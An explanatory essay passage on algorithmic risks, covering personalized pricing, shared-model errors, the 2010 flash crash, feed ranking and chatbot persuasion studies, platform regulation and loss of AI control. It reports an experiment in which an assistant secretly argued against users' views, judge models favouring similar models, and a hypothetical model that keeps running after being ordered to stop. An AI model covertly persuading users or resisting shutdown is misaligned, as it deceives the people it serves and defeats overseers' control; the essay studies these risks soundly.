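Many consumers believe they have encountered personalized pricing. In a survey of 6,941 Chinese users by Xu Ke and Cheng Hua, cited by Hao, only 22% said they had never seen different prices for the same thing. That figure is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because fewer than one in 2,000 of the 15 million questionnaires sent out produced a usable answer, and people who felt cheated may have been more likely to reply. Respondents most often reported price differences between new and existing customers, which can include an ordinary welcome discount.

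Fu cites more specific individual complaints that the China Consumers Association published in 2024, including a hotel site that charged "gold" members more than regular ones and a flight whose price differed by over 900 yuan between three accounts. Fu also mentions a lawsuit against Meituan's operating company over the different delivery fees neighbours paid for the same meal. Such cases are hard to prove because delivery fees and air fares also change from minute to minute with demand.

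Researchers can detect price differences between customers by having many people check a price at the same time. Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative did this with 437 volunteers on the American grocery app Instacart and published the results in December 2025. Prices for the same product in the same shop differed by as much as 23%. Instacart replied that it had assigned the prices at random as a test and had not used personal data, and it soon ended the tests. The study showed that customers paid different prices, but outsiders could not establish why, and a regulator would need the company's records to do so.

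### Article 21 and later pricing rules

Chinese law addresses personal pricing more directly than American law. Rules from 2020 already prohibited it for online travel companies, and antitrust guidelines from 2021 covered platforms with a dominant market position, according to the commentary that CSIS translated. Article 21 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms bars sellers of any size from using algorithms to impose "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms based on consumers' preferences, buying habits or similar characteristics.

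The word "unreasonable" is hard to define. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua found no consensus on its meaning. Of their respondents, 69% accepted lower prices for members or were neutral about them, while 44% objected to prices based on income and 30% approved of them. They therefore suggest judging the procedure more than the price. In their view, a seller should state the reason for a price difference, such as a student discount, and let customers opt out.

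Later rules moved in that direction. Since July 2024, regulations under the Consumer Protection Law have prohibited sellers from setting different prices for the same product under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. Rules on internet platform pricing, in force since April 10, 2026, apply this prohibition to prices based on a person's willingness or ability to pay, preferences and habits. "Without the consumer's knowledge" is easier to check than "unreasonable", because an inspector can look for a notice. But this wording could allow a platform to keep charging loyal customers more if it tells them.

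New York also relies on a notice. Since November 2025, most sellers that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. EU law has required sellers to disclose automated personal pricing since 2022. A shopper who reads such a notice learns that the price is personal, but not whether it is higher or lower than other people's, so she still has to compare prices elsewhere.

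### One model, the same mistakes

Monoculture can do harm even if no price changes and each user of the model is satisfied with it. Consider ten employers who each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If all ten use one model that gives the same answer each time, a good applicant has a 10% chance of being rejected by all of them. The number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, on average one for every good applicant who applies to all ten. But nearly every good applicant gets several offers when errors are independent, whereas with a shared model nine in ten get every offer and the rest get none.

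Partial overlap between the models' errors is enough to cause most of the problem. If half of each employer's errors come from a flaw that all ten models share, about 5% of good applicants are rejected by every employer.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. A good candidate whom one firm overlooks has another chance at a firm that uses an independent method, but not at one that uses the same algorithm.

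Buying models from different suppliers reduces correlated errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. The researchers found a similar overlap when they had models screen CVs.

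Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A company that asks a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it would expect from their separate error rates. These measurements come mostly from tests rather than actual hiring, and nobody has published good figures on how many real applicants every employer in a field rejects for the same reason.

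No major law limits how many employers may use one model. Discrimination law can apply if the shared errors fall on a protected group. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black man over 40 sued the software company Workday after employers that used its screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates. An applicant whom every model rejects for an unusual CV, rather than for age, sex or race, would have no such claim.

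### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets are especially vulnerable to programs that react alike, because each sale changes the price that other programs respond to. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close, or about 9%, and recovered most of the sudden drop within minutes. The SEC and the CFTC, the US regulators of shares and futures, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September:

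1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
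3. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although there were few lasting buyers.
4. Many firms' systems paused automatically because of the sharp price movements, which removed still more buyers. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.
5. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices began to rise.

The selling program worked as its designers intended. It sold more when trading volume was high, because high volume usually means that the market can absorb more sales. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If rapid reselling pushed the volume to 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even with no more real buyers than before.

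The explanation remains disputed. The exchange argued that the firm's sales were too small a part of the day's trading to have caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large fake orders, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and "spoofing" the next year. Investors were also already worried about Greek debt. The crash is therefore better evidence of how separate programs can amplify a fall than of what started it. The programs made the fall worse by responding to the same signals, but they were different programs, so this was not a pure case of monoculture.

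American regulators later introduced price limits for individual shares and revised the rules for halting the whole market. Trading now stops when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. A pause gives people time to judge whether a price makes sense. It works regardless of how the trading programs are designed, but it begins only after prices have started to fall.

### What financial authorities said in 2025 and 2026

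In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and to sell at the same time in a crisis. It added that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many banks to misjudge the same risk, for example by lending too cheaply to the same kind of borrower. The committee also said that trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

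Firms that depend on the same few suppliers are more likely to share weaknesses. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the three outside suppliers of AI models that financial firms named most often accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18% two years earlier. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, urged authorities to monitor this concentration more closely, but noted that they still lacked much of the data to do so.

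In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. Such a test could examine how banks would respond if a model that many of them use began to misprice loans, or if their trading programs all tried to sell the same bonds. A bank that tested only its own model might pass easily because it would assume that other firms were still buying.

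So far, the law has regulated technology suppliers more than models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier, and it puts the most critical suppliers under direct supervision. These rules can reduce the risk that many banks lose a service at once. They do much less about the risk that banks make the same errors because models from different suppliers have the same weaknesses.

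## Effects on opinion and ideology, and their regulation

Algorithms can change public opinion, as they can change prices, even when they work as intended. A *recommender system*, such as the one behind a Facebook or TikTok feed, selects and orders the content each user sees. A chatbot can argue with its user. Either can affect people's exposure (what they see), attitudes (what they think) and behaviour (what they do). Each effect needs its own evidence, because a feed might double the political news someone sees without changing their mind, and someone who changes their mind about a candidate might still not vote.

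### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. X is the easiest to examine because it has published much of its code, including a new version on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In outline, the system does the following for each user:

1. It collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform.
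2. A model predicts how likely the user is to like, repost, reply to or click on each post.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. Posts with high scores go to the top, and the user's reactions inform later predictions.

*x algorithm*, a copy of the 2026 code, gives the formula for the third step:

score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

The company chooses the weights. In the version that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a like counted as half a repost and a reply as 27 reposts, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The table applies those weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

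| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 27 | |
| A recipe | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.205 |
| An insult to a political party | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0.85 |

In a feed that ranks posts by engagement, an insult can score four times as high as a recipe that more people like, because the insult draws angry replies. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting more insults. Politicians who notice that insults do well may also write more of them.

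### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on several large experiments on real feeds. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, they gave some participants a chronological feed for three months. Those participants spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In other experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts, removed political advertisements or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

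These are good experiments, but they don't prove that feeds are politically harmless. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group did not have the usual feed. Most participants had already used the ranked feed for years, and any effect on them might have outlasted a three-month break.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

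In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered X's feed before the user saw it, which let them experiment without the platform's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and the extension moved posts that had at least four. *Science* published their results in 2025.

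The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left participants' feeds unchanged for the first three. Over the next week, some of the 1,256 American participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than a control group, and others saw 23% more. The researchers then asked them to rate the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of growth in American polarization.

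The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2 to more than 4 degrees, so the true effects could be tiny or twice as large as the estimates. The final survey came the day after the experiment, too early to show whether the effects lasted. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. If that holds generally, ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

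*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 US election, participants had either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up, and another added articles from credible news organizations.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Seven of the ten planned outcomes did not change significantly, including news knowledge and support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. A change to the whole platform might have a larger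 effect.

The alternative feeds had little effect on how much time participants spent on the platforms. They spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, so a company would have some reason to hesitate to adopt the feeds.

### Turning X's own algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

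Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime,
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

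Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party did not change. Among people who already used the algorithm, turning it off changed none of these attitudes.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts about 3% more often. It also showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts after switching back to a chronological feed. This could also be why the chronological feeds in the Meta experiments had no detectable effect.

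Another possible explanation is that people who reject a platform's default setting react differently from others. Only about 1,200 participants had previously done so by using the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not adjust for personality. The results also cover only one platform under one owner.

Even so, they point to a possible weakness in EU and Chinese rules that require platforms to let users turn off personalization. If the algorithm mainly affects whom people follow, turning personalization off will do little for long-standing users unless they also review the accounts they follow.

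### Filter bubbles and information cocoons

A *filter bubble* is a feed that shows people mostly what they already agree with, because the algorithm has learned their tastes. Chinese writers and officials usually call this an "information cocoon", a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The evidence for filter bubbles is weak, though the idea is plausible.

On X, the algorithm made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content Democrats saw in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Both figures are low, mainly because people choose to follow accounts they agree with. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research that found little evidence of filter bubbles on Google's search engine or YouTube, but they found that X's algorithm gave extra prominence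 to activists from the user's own side.

In China, the complaint is often about repetition rather than politics. For example, someone who watches one video about cosmetic surgery may get dozens more. A simple measure of repetition is the chance that two random posts from a feed have the same topic:

R = Σ p²

where p is each topic's share of the feed. With five equally common topics, R is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If 80% of posts are about surgery and 20% about football, R is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A platform can reduce R by adding cookery and travel without showing a single opposing opinion, so a rule that requires varied content may leave a political bubble intact.

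Researchers have not yet proved that years of using a narrow feed make people more extreme or less informed. The longest of these experiments lasted six months, and researchers can't easily find a comparison group that has never used such a feed.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most; Science News' *Chatbots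 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot.

Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing that figure with the chatbot results overstates the chatbots' advantage, because a shift on a scale of support is not the same as a changed vote. Participants had also agreed to the conversation and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

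A much larger study examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points on a scale of agreement. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
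|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, a similar-sized model with different training after the first stage | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the user | 0.4 |

Tailoring mattered least, although fear of "microtargeting" has dominated public debate. Facts mattered more, and the most persuasive models used many factual claims, which made them less reliable. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and a more accurate chatbot might be just as persuasive.

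Changing attitudes is different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

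The researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. They had only 15 combinations of model and instructions to compare in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than voting or changing one's diet. Still, a campaign may be able to raise turnout among its supporters without changing anyone's mind.

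Human persuaders don't seem to have an advantage over AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI outperformed elite debaters and professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. It was also better at persuading people to give to charity. All the exchanges were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use facial expressions or tone of voice.

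### Persuasion that the user doesn't notice

These experiments measure the effects of persuasive conversations once they have begun. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how often such conversations arise and how much a chatbot can persuade people by stealth. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

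Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would change support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, the average effect on them would be

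0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

or about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are just much weaker than a full argument. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect at once, before it could fade. If 40% of it survived a month, as in the 2025 British study, it would still be about four times as large as the hidden effect.

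The result is reassuring about topics that users rarely raise, but less so about topics they ask about. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote has also raised the topic herself, so a biased answer could influence her more than a stray remark about basic income would.

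### Could this change an election?

A rough estimate of the effect on a result is

change in vote share = share of voters reached × average change among them

If 5% of voters had a persuasive conversation and it shifted 3% of them to one side, that side would gain 0.15 percentage points. A gain that small would rarely change the result of an election, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 of nearly six million votes. Rival campaigns can use the same tools, though, so their effects may partly cancel out.

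Effects this small are hard to detect. In a simple experiment on a close race, researchers would need about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point. None of the experiments on X had nearly that many. They found no change in party allegiance, which rules out large effects but not ones that could decide a close election.

Experiments on individuals can also miss the effects of scale. When researchers change only some users' feeds, politicians and journalists still write for everyone else's. They might write differently if a platform changed its ranking for all users. These experiments cannot measure that effect, which could be larger than the effect on any single reader.

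In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly come first. The agencies' reports were evidence of an attempt to manipulate voters and showed that many people had seen the videos, but the court had to act without evidence of how many people voted for Georgescu because of them.

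### The EU's Digital Services Act

Eleven days after the Romanian ruling, the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok under the Digital Services Act of 2022. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and children, every year and before major changes. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing how content is ranked.

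Outside auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that version easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to keep it on when a user reopens the app.

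In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The fine did not concern X's ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the new recommender system based on Grok, the company's AI model. The next month it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and highly personalized recommendations, broke the Act. American plaintiffs have sued over similar features under product liability law.

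It is easier to prove that an advertising archive is incomplete than that a feed harms civic discourse, which may be why the first fine did not concern such harm. Since October 2025, the Act has partly addressed this difficulty by allowing approved researchers to request internal data from platforms to study systemic risks. If the platforms hand over the data, researchers could run tests as large as the 2020 ones without depending on a company's goodwill.

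### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The Digital Services Act was written for platforms, but Article 5 of the AI Act covers any AI system, including a chatbot. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines for a large company can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

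This ban probably wouldn't cover the secret campaign about basic income. The assistant hid its purpose, which looks deceptive, but a tiny change in attitude is neither a decision nor a significant harm. The ban would much more clearly cover a chatbot that tricked people into missing an election, because it would change their behaviour and stop them from voting. The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

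Telling people that they are dealing with AI may not protect them much from persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages shifted support for various policies by almost ten points out of 100. Nearly 95% of readers who saw an AI label believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as other readers. A warning about bias may work better, though a company that secretly slants its chatbot is unlikely to give one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

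### China's recommendation rules and registry

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms began with a worry about political control. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traces them to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. That personalization threatened the Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative and decide which stories people saw. Officials later added protections for workers and consumers under pressure from the public and academics, including the outcry over the *Renwu* report on delivery riders.

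| | EU: Digital Services Act | China: 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content the ranking must favour | None | "Mainstream values" and "positive energy" |
| User's choice | At least one option without profiling | An option without personal characteristics, or an off switch |
| Control over the profile | An easy way to choose between the available rankings | A right to select or delete the tags used for recommendations |
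| Assessment | Yearly, with an outside audit and a public report | Companies' own assessments, which go to the regulator |
| Main enforcer | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Chinese platforms must also let staff manually adjust lists of popular searches and topics to reflect mainstream values. A "trending" list may therefore differ from what is most popular.

The filings that the rules require from services able to shape public opinion go into a national registry, where the public sees only a short summary. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, give the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network similar to X. Its filing amounts to this formula:

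heat = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate

An outsider could have guessed most of that. The regulator receives more, including the names and sources of the training data, any use of biometric or personal information, and the company's assessment of its own security, but it does not appear to get the code. At one meeting, staff from ByteDance, which owns Toutiao and TikTok, had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials. Sheehan and Du still expect the registry to become more useful, because officials can learn from it what they don't know and what to demand next.

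The regulator also enforces the rules through campaigns, including one from April to December 2022 that involved self-assessments by companies and on-site inspections. In its November 2024 campaign, which also covered pricing and delivery work, the regulator made information cocoons a main target and told platforms to offer more variety. The following year, Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, published an explanation of its ranking. Outsiders can't easily check whether feeds became more varied, because Chinese law gives independent researchers no equivalent of the EU's right to request data.

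China's newer rules have also moved from feeds to chatbots. Since January 2023, companies have had to label AI-generated content that could mislead the public. More detailed labelling rules followed in 2025, and rules on humanlike chatbots in 2026. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan defends the whole series as a quick response to concrete problems, such as manipulation of public opinion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

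### Do such rules let governments steer opinion?

A government that can order changes to a feed may use that power to favour itself. In China this is partly the purpose of the rules. Bundtzen (2022) argues in *What China’s Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* that users can choose only within the limits of what the Communist Party considers positive. They can turn off personalized recommendations, but the chronological or general feed that replaces them is still censored. The regulator is also a party office, so it isn't independent of the people whose reputation it protects. Zhang is right that China acted early on real problems, but the government can still use the rules to favour itself.

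The objection also applies, to some extent, to European law. Bundtzen quotes two critics of Western proposals. Daphne Keller of Stanford University points out that an auditor still has to decide which content is harmful before judging whether an algorithm spreads too much of it. Ellen Judson of the think tank Demos calls many such rules "a content measure looking like a systems change". "Civic discourse" is a vague phrase, and the Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, is a political body rather than an independent regulator.

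In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the EU's Digital Services Act, wrote to remind Elon Musk, the owner of X, of the platform's duty to limit harmful content. He sent the letter shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, on X. A regulator's warning at such a time looks like political pressure, whatever its legal basis. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president, and he left office the next month. In December 2025 the US government, which regards the Act as censorship, barred him from the country.

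European regulation still differs greatly from China's. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to promote any particular opinion, it requires them to protect freedom of expression among other rights, and companies can challenge the Commission in court. European newspapers could also criticize Breton. These safeguards depend on independent courts and a free press, so a government that faces neither could copy the Act's text and use it for censorship.

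Another reply is that an unregulated feed isn't neutral either. The company sets the weights, and X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023 without any government order. Musk may not have intended this, since earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he bought the company. Either way, deregulation leaves the power to steer opinion with owners, whom voters cannot remove.

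Some remedies would give less of this power to either side. Bundtzen discusses removing the share button from a post after two rounds of sharing, which would slow true and false posts equally. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, removing reshared posts reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but participants also learned less about the news, so a content-neutral rule can still make people less informed.

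She also discusses "middleware", the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that users would choose an outside company to rank their feed, as they might choose a newspaper. The browser extensions in the recent experiments show that this is technically possible. But middleware companies would need access to posts by users' friends, which raises privacy problems, and many people might pick a ranking that flatters their own side. Even so, users would be choosing for themselves, and neither a government nor a platform's owner could choose for everyone.

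### Who controls TikTok's algorithm?

The United States has responded to the fear of foreign influence mainly by restricting who can own a platform. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Congress worried that China's government could collect Americans' data or order ByteDance to change what TikTok showed them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to data. It did not decide whether the fear of manipulation alone would have justified the law. That question is harder because choosing what to show people can be protected speech.

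In January 2026 a new company took over TikTok's American data and algorithm. The software firm Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The new company is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Within days, some users accused the company of suppressing posts critical of President Trump, while the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. The change of owner gave outsiders no new way to find out which explanation was right.

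## How the three kinds of risk could combine into a catastrophe

Algorithms have already done serious harm, but people have usually been able to stop it. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, and share prices in the 2010 flash crash began to recover after a brief trading halt. A catastrophe is harm that is too large to absorb or too lasting to undo. California's law on the most advanced AI models sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

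Each category of risk could lead to a catastrophe. An unreliable system could shut down infrastructure such as a power grid. People could lose the ability to direct or stop a very capable AI system. Economic and political functions could also pass to AI so gradually that no single step looks dangerous.

### Failures that spread between systems

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines harms that arise when AI agents interact and that nobody could predict by studying one agent alone. In one scenario, agents that trade and manage electricity on a power grid might imitate each other's trades and make prices swing, or settle on high prices without an agreement. In another, welfare agencies' systems end up scoring citizens although nobody planned it. These cases are imagined, so although they help engineers decide what to test, they don't show how likely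 a blackout is.

Some of the connections already exist. Dutch welfare agencies, for example, exchange data automatically through a network called SUWInet. Segeren and colleagues argue that harm in such a network comes from how software, staff and institutions interact, so an inspector who checks only one agency can miss it.

### A hypothetical blackout

In this invented example, thirty companies run neighbouring parts of a power grid.

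1. All thirty adopt the same AI model to forecast demand and schedule supply, because it makes half as many serious errors as their old methods.
2. The model works well for six years. Experienced planners retire, and their successors have never scheduled a day's power by hand.
3. A heatwave coincides with thick wildfire smoke, a combination missing from the training data. The model overestimates solar power in every region at once.
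4. A company that runs short would normally buy power from its neighbours, but now they are short too.
5. Staff notice the error and have the authority to override the model, but they can't produce a workable schedule in time. The grid fails.

The yearly risk of such a blackout is roughly

P = d × s × f

where d is the chance of a serious forecasting error, s the chance that neighbours can't help when one occurs, and f the chance that staff then can't take over in time. Suppose that before the companies adopted the model, these were 2%, 5% and 10%. The risk was 1 in 10,000 a year. With the shared model they are 1%, 90% and 60%, and the risk is about 1 in 185. The model halved the error rate, but the risk of a blackout became 54 times as high.

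Regular drills that brought f back to 10% would cut the risk to about 1 in 1,100. That is still nine times the original figure, because the companies would still share a defect. The loss of skill in step 2 is the least certain part of the scenario, since there is only weak evidence that professionals lose skills lastingly. CrowdStrike's faulty update makes the shared defect more plausible, and recovery from that update depended on technicians who could still repair computers by hand.

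### What counts as losing control of AI

The power companies could switch their model off at any time, but they couldn't manage without it. "Loss of control" usually means something narrower than this kind of dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines it as general-purpose AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it more broadly, covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

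Suppose engineers order a model to stop, but it keeps running for six hours until they cut the power. This fits the EU definition of loss of control but not Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the engineers regained control easily. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found similar differences between definitions throughout the literature. It proposes grading cases as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control.

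None of these definitions covers the overworked bank clerk who accepts every credit score. Her bank can give her more time or stop using the software tomorrow, and the scoring program can't prevent either. Her case becomes relevant when many people defer to software as she does. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so much that they no longer really govern it.

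Active loss of control requires three conditions. A system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by restricting a model's access, even when they don't fully understand its tendencies. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

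### OpenAI's pauses and METR's review

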